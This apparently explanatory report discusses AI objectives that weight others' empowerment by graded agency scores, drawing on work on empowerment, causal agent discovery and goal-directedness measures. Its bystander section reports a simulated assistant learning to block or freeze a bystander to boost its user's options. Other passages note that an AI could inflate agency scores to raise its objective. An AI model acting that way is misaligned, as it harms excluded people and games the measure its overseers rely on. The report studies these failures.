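# Weighting empowerment by degree of agency: graded goal-directedness scores in objectives for AI that empowers others

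## Why an AI that empowers others must decide who counts

In empowerment-based assistance, an AI system tries to increase other agents' ability to act, instead of working out what they want and getting it for them. The usual alternative is to infer a person's goals, express them as a reward function (a score for how good each outcome is for that person) and maximize the score. Inferred reward functions are often wrong, and a system that strongly optimizes a slightly wrong one can do a lot of damage. Mobility, money, health and information help with nearly any goal, so an assistant can provide them without knowing the person's goal. For example, a robot can clear corridors and unlock doors without knowing where the person is going.

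The designer must still decide whose ability to act the system should increase. The answer is obvious with one robot and one person in a laboratory, but a hospital contains nurses, patients and visitors. A more capable system, with a model of the wider world, would also encounter animals, companies, other AI programs and thermostats, and someone would have to decide which of them count as "others". One option is a yes-or-no test of agency that gives full weight to every entity that passes and none to the rest. The alternative is to weight each entity by how much its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal.

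### Measuring the ability to act

The standard measure of empowerment comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one quantity to capture what is common to several things that organisms seem to seek: sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee, money for a person. Each gives its owner more options. Counting the available actions is a poor measure of those options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times.

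So they borrowed from information theory and treated an agent's actions as messages that it sends into the world. The mutual information I(A; S′) between the action A and the later state S′ is the number of bits that an observer of the later state learns, on average, about which action came before. That number depends on how often the agent picks each action. Empowerment is the largest value it can take over all the ways of picking, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel:

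E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Suppose a person is in a room with four buttons, each of which reliably opens a different door. If the person presses them equally often, an observer who doesn't know which button was pressed faces four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the observer knows the button, no uncertainty remains, so the person's empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four buttons opened the same door, there would be no uncertainty to remove, and empowerment would be 0 bits. More generally, perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes gives log₂ N bits, a formula that *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also gives.

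Noise lowers empowerment. If every button opens a door at random, the observer's uncertainty is 2 bits both before and after learning which button was pressed, so empowerment is 0 even though a door opens each time. If each button opens its own door half the time and the next door along the other half, learning the button reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so empowerment is 1 bit, the same as with two buttons that always work.

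Researchers differ on where the channel should end. Klyubin and colleagues ended it at the agent's own sensors, so control that the agent can never perceive doesn't count. For example, if a neurosurgeon sees that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you never notice any effect, you gain no empowerment from it. A drawback of this definition is that standing in front of a mirror looks very empowering. Many later authors instead measure the effect on states of the world, and E refers to this version from here on.

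Because of the "max" in the formula, the capacity measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it will do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent at the top of a cliff, which might prefer to have the option of jumping without ever taking it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used to score a situation, not to predict behaviour, and that the formula contains no variable for goals.

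That absence causes problems even with a single person. If a machine scrambled someone's keystrokes beyond recognition and the result determined the future, that person would have a very large channel capacity but no way to use it for anything. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and replace it with a measure based on how many goals a person can reliably reach.

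### Switches and rivers

The missing goal causes a second problem when there are many entities, because computing E requires only a variable to call the "action" and a later variable that depends on it.

If we treat the two positions of a lamp switch as actions and the lamp's condition as the later state, the switch has 1 bit of empowerment, because its two actions lead reliably to two different states. This is true whether the switch flips at random or has sat untouched for ten years, because the formula ranges over every possible distribution of positions. A river that can break into any of four channels in the spring flood, each watering a different field, has 2 bits. That is as many as the person with the four buttons has, even though the river has no goals. An AI that maximized the plain sum of everything's empowerment would have as much reason to clear a blocked river channel as to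 unlock a door for somebody.

Klyubin and colleagues could ignore the question of who counts because they started with an agent. Their definition of empowerment assumes something with a sensor and an actuator that is free to choose any sequence of actions, and they present the measure as applying to any sensorimotor apparatus. It measures how much control the apparatus has, assuming that the apparatus is an agent.

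Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) make the same point formally in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent as a rule that produces an action (possibly at random) from the history so far, and an environment as a rule that produces an observation from the history so far. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every environment into an agent, so environments have empowerment too. They prove that an environment's empowerment equals the agent's plasticity, meaning how much observations can shape what the agent does. By this definition, the weather has empowerment over anyone who acts differently because of it.

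They also suggest, and label as speculation, that a system is an agent if and only if both its empowerment and its plasticity are above zero. This would exclude the random switch, since nothing influences it. But a river changes course in response to rain, silt and dams, so it meets both conditions, and so does a thermostat. An objective for AI also needs to reflect whether the entity's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal.

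### A weighted sum

Suppose some procedure gives each entity i an agency score aᵢ between 0 and 1. A general objective for the AI is then

J = Σ w(aᵢ) · Eᵢ

where Eᵢ is the entity's empowerment and w is a function that turns its agency score into a weight. The binary rule sets w to 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Graded weighting lets w rise smoothly, the simplest choice being w(a) = a.

Published work includes objectives based on empowerment and several scores for agency, among them maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares how well a goal predicts an entity's choices with how well chance does. But no published objective seems to multiply empowerment by such a score. The combined formulas in this report, and the calculations that use them, are built from published parts but do not appear in the cited papers.

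To see why agency is graded, suppose an AI can open a gate, which would give a dog 2 more bits of empowerment, or unlock a cupboard, which would give a person 1 more bit. The person's agency score is 0.9, and the dog's is about 0.5, which is also the threshold.

| Dog's score | Rule | Value of gate | Value of cupboard | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | binary | 2 | 1 | gate |
| 0.48 | binary | 0 | 1 | cupboard |
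| 0.52 | graded | 1.04 | 0.9 | gate |
| 0.48 | graded | 0.96 | 0.9 | gate |

Under the binary rule, a measurement error of 0.04 that lowers the dog's score to 0.48 excludes the dog entirely. The AI would then pick the cupboard even if it were worth only a hundredth of a bit to the person. Under the graded rule, the same error changes the value of the gate by 0.08. With these numbers, the AI's choice still flips at a score of 0.45, but the two options have the same value under J at that score, so a small error around it reduces J only slightly.

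### Who has counted so far

Earlier work mostly avoided deciding who counts by naming the beneficiary in advance. Salge and Polani considered a robot that maximizes a person's empowerment alongside its own. In one of their simulations, a laser that can't hurt the robot blocks the person's way. The robot's best position is in the beam, where it blocks the laser so the person can pass.

The published work closest to J is older and comes from video games. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game that maximizes a weighted sum of three quantities: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's own empowerment (0.2), and the companion's influence over what the player perceives (0.3), which keeps the companion close enough to help. They found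 these values by experiment and chose their order to match the companion's duties. The weights do not depend on any measurement of agency.

More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied the idea to language models, again with the user as the beneficiary. In its study, 18 people tried an assistant trained to raise their empowerment and preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

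A more ambitious version, meant for AI at or above human level, has no designated user. Such a system would find the agents in its model of the world and increase their power, much as a selfish system would increase its own. The argument for it is that almost any long-term goal requires gaining power first, so the AI needn't learn anyone's values in detail. How broadly it recognized agency would determine who benefits, including whether it helped animals, aliens or the Earth as a whole.

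### What a weight of zero does to a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested what happens to someone the objective leaves out. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes. The user and bystander were simulated humans that followed fixed path-planning programs and earned a reward for reaching a star. In some grids, they had to touch a key first. Both could stand on the star at once, so they weren't competing. The assistant learned by trial and error, didn't know either human's goal, and was rewarded based only on the user's options.

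The team measured those options in four ways: an estimate of empowerment that assumes the user moves at random, the variance of the user's possible final states, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's final state. They also varied what the assistant could do. In one grid it could push and pull boxes, and it learned to push a box across the hallway that the bystander needed and leave it there, even though stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In another grid it had no body, but could move any box or freeze the bystander for four time steps. It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more as training went on. The bystander was worse off in all four example grids under all four measures.

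Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variants of the push-and-pull grid by moving the key and the star. Under the empowerment objective, the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box.

The 110 variants establish that, given a narrow bottleneck, the harm doesn't depend on the two humans wanting conflicting things. They are not an estimate of how often assistants would harm people in real buildings, because the researchers designed the layout by hand around the bottleneck and started the user trapped in a corner, to get a strong contrast.

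Next they added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, with the same weight as the user's. This worked better than they had expected. Across the 106 bad layouts, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the other 48%. The user's reward fell significantly compared with the original assistant, while the bystander's rose.

In the notation of J, the first assistant used weights of 1 and 0, and the second used 1 and 1. No one tested a weight in between, such as 0.5. It might produce a compromise, or the assistant might switch abruptly from one behaviour to the other, because a box is either in the hallway or not. The first assistant gave the bystander a weight of 0 because of its role. Both humans ran the same kind of program, so a sensible agency score would have rated them about equally, and graded weighting would have come close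 to the equal-weight objective. Grading matters only when the two differ in agency, as when the bystander is a dog or a delivery robot.

Yang and colleagues point out that even the equal-weight sum requires the assistant to know which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. J requires both this information and an agency score for every entity that might count.

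### Two open questions

Graded weighting may not get rid of the cutoff problem. A steep enough w is effectively a cutoff, and someone has to choose the steepness. A gentle w gives a little weight to nearly everything, which can add up. If a river channel scores 0.01 and has 2 bits of empowerment, a hundred such channels contribute as much to J as one person who scores 1 and also has 2 bits.

The AI can raise J by giving an entity more options, as intended, but also by raising the entity's agency score. Under w(a) = a, if an animal has 4 bits of empowerment, raising its score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to J without giving it any new options. The higher score might reflect a real improvement in the animal's ability to pursue its goals, or the AI might only have made the animal's behaviour look more purposeful.

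## A yes-or-no test: finding agents in a causal model

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a formal yes-or-no test of agency in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. They wanted to help researchers analyse the incentives of AI systems, not to decide whom an AI should help, but their test produces the list of agents in a model that the binary rule needs. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its notion of "functional agency" on their definition.

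The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm is an agent because it picks the price it expects to bring in the most profit, and would probably pick a different one if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

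### The mouse on the ice

The test uses causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. To check for an arrow from one variable to another, an experimenter changes the first, holds all the others fixed, and sees whether the second changes.

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. The graph is D → X → U.

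This graph would look the same if a coin toss, instead of the mouse, picked the direction. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables to distinguish the two cases. Each ordinary, or "object-level," variable gets a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on the variables that feed into it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese probability q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

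The two layers allow two kinds of experiment. Placing the mouse in the left square for a single run is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it. Moving the cheese to the left for every future run is a mechanism intervention. The mouse can learn about it over repeated trials, and the experimenter records which way it goes after its behaviour has settled.

The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are as follows:

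| p | q | If it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |

Only the cheese probability differs between the first and second rows, and a mouse that wants cheese changes its decision rule in response. The procedure therefore draws an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Only the ice differs between the first and third rows, and the rule also changes, so the procedure draws another arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.

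The next step is to find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position have no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which mattered only for getting the cheese. The arrow from the mechanism of U survives this kind of check because U has no further effects to cut off. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal if the response also disappears when the mouse's choice has no effects at all. If the response remained, the mouse would be reacting to the cheese for some reason other than what its choice brings about.

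Finally, the procedure labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and as a utility (a goal) if its mechanism sends one. Here, D is a decision, U is its goal, and the model contains one agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents optimize perfectly and that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely.

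### What the test gets right

The river with four channels fails this test, although it met the condition that Abel and colleagues suggested for agency. If someone swapped the fields that the channels water, the river would flood as before. The lamp switch fails too. A person passes easily, since you can tell them that the buttons now open different doors.

The test can do this because it depends on what a system would do if conditions changed. A record of the rock's behaviour contains only a blocked pipe, not what the rock would do if conditions changed, which is why Kenton and colleagues criticize scores based on compressing such records.

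### Any adaptation at all

The binary rule can take its weights for J directly from this test. The problem is that the procedure draws an arrow if the intervention changes the distribution of behaviour by any amount.

For example, two greenhouse controllers might each water one of two trays every morning, where one tray holds seedlings and the other is empty. Both choose setting A, which waters the seedlings, on 90% of mornings, and this keeps the seedlings moist. Then someone swaps the pipes, so that setting A waters the empty tray. The first controller has a weak learning circuit, and after months of soil sensor readings, it chooses A on 89% of mornings. The second stays at 90%. We assume that the first controller's change also passes the other checks.

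The controllers now differ on about one morning in a hundred, and each has 1 bit of empowerment, but the first adds 1 to J and the second adds 0. A third controller that dropped from 90% to 10%, and so nearly always watered the seedlings again, would have the same weight as the first.

An experimenter would also struggle to tell the first two controllers apart. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing 89% from 90% takes about 15,000 mornings, or 40 years, under each arrangement of the pipes. In a shorter trial, both controllers would probably get a weight of 0. The cutoff therefore depends in practice on the length of the trial, although in theory it is exactly zero adaptation.

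The theorem's proof covers only perfect optimizers, so it doesn't apply to a controller that shifts by one percentage point. A perfect optimizer either has a reason to switch or doesn't, so a yes-or-no answer loses much less information about it. But J has to weigh real animals and people, who adapt partially and late.

Several of the same researchers treat adaptation as a matter of degree in *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues). They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs after a change compared with before, and how many kinds of change it can handle. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, differences in degree that the binary test doesn't capture.

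### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen networks

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stops changing when training ends.

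This makes sense for studying where goal-directed behaviour comes from, but it is awkward for J, which requires a weight for the thermostat itself. If the thermostat gets a weight of 1 because of its designers' adaptation, so does almost every purpose-built tool, and the AI then has a reason to give more options to tools as well as to the people who use them.

Leaving out the creation process causes the opposite problem. In the comments on Zac Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that both are like the thermostat, with evolution as the designer. He contrasted them with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. He counted humans as proper agents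 but thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. If only proper agents count and the ant isn't one, its empowerment gets no weight, even though its behaviour was adapted over many generations.

The test doesn't clearly classify language models as agents or non-agents. Their weights are usually fixed after training, but as MacDermott and colleagues point out in their post, they can be taught some things in the prompt. A fixed network that reads about a change and acts differently has adapted, so it could pass the test, but the same network might fail if no one told it about the change.

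### Labels chosen by hand

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and two colleagues compare the test with their own graded measure, MEG. Two of the four, Matt MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on the earlier paper. Their main complaint is that someone must label each variable by hand as object-level or mechanism, and the definition doesn't specify how.

Their example is a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and then moves towards it or away. The procedure identifies no agent when the model is drawn with three ordinary variables (the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and whether it gets the cheese), but it identifies one when the model is drawn with mechanism variables. They consider the two drawings essentially the same causal model, yet under the binary rule, switching from the first to the second would change the mouse's weight from 0 to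 1.

Everitt had already given a partial answer when Carey raised a similar objection. In a repeated situation, the labels follow from the repetition. In the paper's example, a program repeatedly chooses among slot machines, and its second choice depends on what the first one paid. Removing the first round from the graph leaves an arrow from the payoff mechanism to the program's policy. This works well for slot machines and laboratory mice, but it helps less with a decision that somebody faces only once.

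MacDermott and colleagues also note that the earlier test assumes the goal is already a variable in the model, whereas MEG treats goals as hypotheses that the observer adds. MEG gives a continuous score, which they think fits Dennett's view better. They ran MEG in small simulations and describe the earlier procedure as theoretical. Everitt had said in the forum discussion that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant", because the purpose was to clarify concepts. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures behaviour under the conditions the system actually meets, so a goal that merely fits those conditions can be mistaken for the real one. They suggest that interventions like those in the earlier test might fix this.

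The test's result depends on which variables the model includes, as well as how they are labelled. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which someone then builds. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision, but if the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends entirely on such choices.

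J is a sum over agents, so it also depends on how many agents the procedure finds. A common design in reinforcement learning has an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that guides those choices by predicting rewards. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of this program and one in a coarser model. When a person and a robot share the same goal, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the procedure merges them into a single agent that makes all of their decisions. This error is a problem for an assistant, because an AI that fully shared its user's goal could count its own power as the user's.

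### People with no options

In their post, MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, because nothing he does has any effect in that model. They also don't use "agent" for a completely paralysed person who has no way to choose an action.

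Under J, the value of repairing the sprinkler depends on when the AI computes Mr Jones's weight. If the AI computes it while the sprinkler is broken and then keeps it fixed, the repair is worth 0. If it recomputes the weight after the repair, the repair is worth 1 bit. Recomputing seems better for Mr Jones, but it also lets the AI raise its score by getting more entities to pass the test. A model that covered more of Mr Jones's life would avoid the problem, since he can still walk around the garden, but it might not help the paralysed person.

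### The case for equal standing

The best argument for a binary rule is that it doesn't rank the people who pass. Suppose two patients have agency scores of 0.9 and 0.6, perhaps because the second is confused after an operation. Under w(a) = a, a bit of empowerment for the first counts for 50% more than a bit for the second. The AI would therefore favour the clear-headed patient when choosing between similar benefits, whereas a good nurse would be more likely to favour the confused one.

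Political philosophers call the alternative a range property, an idea that *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes from John Rawls. Something either has a range property or lacks it, even though the underlying quantities vary. For example, a point near the edge of a circle is as much inside it as the center is. Similarly, Rawls held that people are equal because they have certain moral powers to a required minimum degree, and that having more of these powers gives no one higher standing. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, argues that a person's status should depend on having the range property and not directly on the scalar properties underneath.

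Some defenders of this view say that differences above the threshold are morally arbitrary. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, replies that this doesn't explain why the range property should be the basis of equality. Another problem is how to treat those who fall just outside the range. *Artificial Persons* describes a hypothetical AI system that has the moral powers Rawls required but falls slightly short of the range of ordinary human sentience. Its position is much like that of the second greenhouse controller.

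*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes between giving some beings' interests less weight and giving those beings different kinds of protection. For example, a rule requiring consent might apply only above a threshold, while basic welfare protections apply more widely. Graded J gives some beings' interests less weight, and an AI's designers could add the different kinds of protection as separate rules.

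But the equality argument only requires w to be constant among those who pass. It puts little constraint on w below that point, so w need not drop suddenly to zero. A designer could set w(a) = a/0.6 for scores up to 0.6, and w(a) = 1 above that. Both hospital patients would then have a weight of 1. If a dog's measured score slipped from 0.52 to 0.48, its weight would fall from about 0.87 to 0.80 instead of to zero. This approach needs a score with values between yes and no, which the causal test doesn't provide.

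## The probability that a system is an agent and not a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that a system is an agent and not a device. It compares explanations of the system's behaviour as a device, which follows a mechanical rule that turns inputs into outputs, with explanations of it as an agent, which pursues a goal more or less competently. Explanations count for more if they are short and predict the behaviour well. The result lies between 0 and 1, so a designer could use it directly as the agency score in J.

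### The intentional stance

The two kinds of explanation come from Dennett, whose view of agents also inspired the causal test. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing works as designed, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

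The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs.

The intentional stance works on people, most other mammals, clams, chess computers and even lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to protect a water pump. An AI that empowered everything the stance works on would therefore empower lightning too. It is more useful to ask how much better the intentional stance works than a mechanical description, which Orseau and colleagues quantify.

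### Pricing the two explanations

Here, a device is any function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and gives probabilities for the next output. An agent is a goal u plus a policy that picks one of the best actions for that goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1.

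In the general version of the measure, the prior probability of an explanation halves with each extra bit of its length ℓ. The totals for devices and goals are

D = Σ over devices d of 2^(−ℓ(d)) · P(outputs | inputs, d)

G = Σ over goals u of 2^(−ℓ(u)) · P(outputs | inputs, u)

Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two families, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

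Suppose a 30-bit rule and a 20-bit goal predict some behaviour equally well, and every other explanation is far less probable. The goal's prior is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large as the rule's, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.999. If the rule also took 20 bits, the probability would be 0.5.

Kenton and colleagues treat the measure as a form of compression. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record something that a model predicts with probability p. If the behaviour has probability G under a model of the system as an agent pursuing a goal, and probability D under a model of it as a device, then recording it with the agent model saves log₂(G/D) bits. Each bit saved doubles the odds that the system is an agent and not a device.

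Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stone, a thermostat and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Newton's laws predict the whole path of a thrown stone, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why that path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network is entirely reactive and can play well without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, far longer than "it wants to win at Go".

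Under the causal test, a frozen network generally doesn't count as an agent, and neither does a thermostat on its own, but here the network scores close to 1 and the thermostat about 0.5. With w(a) = a, two thermostats would then add about as much to J as one person if all three had the same empowerment.

The scores also depend on how the observer penalizes computation. A device can contain a planning program and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding the planner to the description. This limits the agent explanation's advantage, measured in bits. To weaken the limit, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the time they take to compute. But the agent explanation isn't penalized for its planning time, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for a goal's length, with a prior of 2^(−2ℓ(u)).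 They offer the factor of 2 as an example, without deriving it, yet it could determine whether a borderline entity gets any help.

### Balloons in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested the measure in a gridworld with walls and four balloons in fixed positions. They moved a triangle along various paths and compared the device and agent explanations for each path. As a device, the triangle reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations, and with four possible moves in each, there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. As an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, and each is equally likely to be its goal at the start.

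The table gives the results, converted from natural logarithms to bits.

| Path | Bits as device | Bits as agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | device, over 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | agent, 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 121 | 104 | agent, 98,000 to 1 |
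| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 | agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | device, 12 to 1 |

(The published figures for the wall-follower don't agree with each other, and the table uses the smaller odds.)

The verdicts match what most people would say, but the odds are a poor guide to how well the triangle pursued its goal. The triangle that went straight to its balloon got odds of 940 to 1, while the one that took 66 steps to make a 36-step journey got odds about a hundred times higher. A long walk through a difficult maze provides more evidence, and Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard enough to reach to make up for the poor route.

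The change of balloon shows how much the probability depends on the observer's model of a goal. The path takes 44 bits if the model lets an agent switch goals partway through. If the agent must keep one goal, the same path takes 133 bits, and the odds become about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. So a person who set off for the kitchen and then turned back to answer the door could have a weight of almost 1 or almost 0, depending on whether the designer had allowed for changes of goal.

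The result also depends on which goals are listed. The program couldn't test the explanation that the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", which Orseau and colleagues call tempting, because the only goals on its list were the four balloons.

### Probability that it counts, or degree of agency

A weight of 0.8 in J could be either a probability or a degree of agency. If it is a probability, the entity either counts fully or doesn't count, and the AI is 80% sure that it counts. Multiplying the entity's empowerment by 0.8 then gives its expected contribution under this binary rule. If the weight is a degree, it describes how agentic the entity is, even if the AI knows everything relevant about it.

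The output of *Agents and Devices* is a probability, and it behaves like one. Suppose an entity repeatedly chooses between two directions and moves towards a goal 80% of the time. One model predicts this with probability 0.8, and its rival is a coin flip. They start at even odds. Each move towards the goal multiplies the odds in favour of the goal model by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each move away multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The expected evidence per choice is

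0.8 · log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits

or about 0.19 nats, the equivalent unit for natural logarithms. If exactly 80% of the observed moves are towards the goal, the weight grows as follows:

| Choices observed | Odds for the goal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7 to 1 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 47 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 15,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |

The entity behaves the same way throughout, and only the length of the record changes. In a hospital, a nurse whom the AI had watched for weeks would have a weight of nearly 1, while a visitor whom it had seen make ten choices would have a weight of 0.87.

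With enough data, this probability becomes a binary rule again. Under the same two models, an entity that moves towards the goal in 67% of 1,000 choices has odds of about 280,000 to 1 in favour of being an agent. At 65%, the odds are about 4 million to 1 against. The cutoff of 66% follows from the 0.8 and 0.5 in the models, and nobody chose it directly.

Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates instead of fixing the success rate at 80%. In this example, averaging lowers the odds after 50 choices to about 2,100 to 1, because the goal model has to learn the rate from the data. It also lowers the cutoff to chance, so an entity that moves towards the goal 60% of the time would also end up with a weight near 1, though only after more choices. Similarly, the causal test gave full weight to any greenhouse controller that adapted at all.

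A coin flip is a weak alternative to the agent explanation, though, because a reflex that turns the entity towards the goal 80% of the time is also a device and predicts the choices just as well as the agent explanation does. If the observer's list includes that reflex, the odds stop growing and stay close to the ratio of the two priors. The weight can then stay at an intermediate value indefinitely, as it does for the thermostat. But that value reflects the lengths of the two explanations, so an entity with a 60% success rate could settle at the same value.

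Xu and Rivera (2024) describe a related difficulty in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They train a classifier to distinguish policies that are nearly optimal for some randomly chosen goal from policies picked at random, and use the resulting odds as their score. They warn that if this task is too easy, the classifier's outputs might cluster near 0 or 1. They treat this as a numerical problem and suggest comparing policies in stages, through intermediate baselines. This would make the score easier to compute but no less extreme, because the ratios from the stages multiply to the same overall odds.

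If a weight is the probability that a system is an agent, and a dog either is an agent or isn't, then its weight should approach 0 or 1 as the AI observes the dog. Graded weighting therefore softens the cutoff only while evidence is scarce, and two animals that behave almost identically can still end up with weights of 1 and 0.

It is also unclear what the AI would become sure of. Orseau and colleagues say that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device, and that their probability measures how much sense it makes, for a given observer, to call the system an agent. A 2021 forum essay, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, similarly recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat them that way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that agency comes in degrees, but leaves a mathematical definition of goals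 and beliefs to future work.

A score for the degree reading must not change just because the record gets longer. One way to ensure this is to average the evidence per choice instead of adding it up. The entity above then scores 0.28 bits whether it has made 50 choices or 50,000. A two-way choice provides at most 1 bit, so the score lies between 0 and 1. An entity with a success rate of 60% would score 0.03, and one that never missed would score 1. MEG works on this principle, and MacDermott and colleagues report 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

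### Two objections from the causal side

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to measuring agency by compression. One concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its whole policy takes one bit to write down, and describing the policy by its goal can't be shorter. Their own test can handle such a system, because even a one-bit policy may change when its consequences change.

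How serious this is depends on whether the weight is read as a probability or a degree of agency. A score near 0.5 reasonably reflects ignorance if it is a probability, but would be a mistake if it is a degree, because having few options doesn't make a choice less purposeful. A patient deciding whether to consent to an operation has only two options but may have thought about them for weeks. More observations help only if they come from varied situations, since "always go right" is as short a description as "get the cheese on the right". The maze provided that variety, with walls and corridors that a simple reaction couldn't handle.

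Their other objection is that the record of the rock in the pipe doesn't show what the rock would do under other conditions. The formulas partly answer this, because they give the probability of outputs for given inputs, and an experimenter can supply new inputs. If someone widens the pipe and the rock stays the same, the hypothesis that the rock has the goal of blocking the pipe predicts badly, and its probability falls. Orseau and colleagues didn't run experiments of this kind, and the balloons in the experiments they did run never moved.

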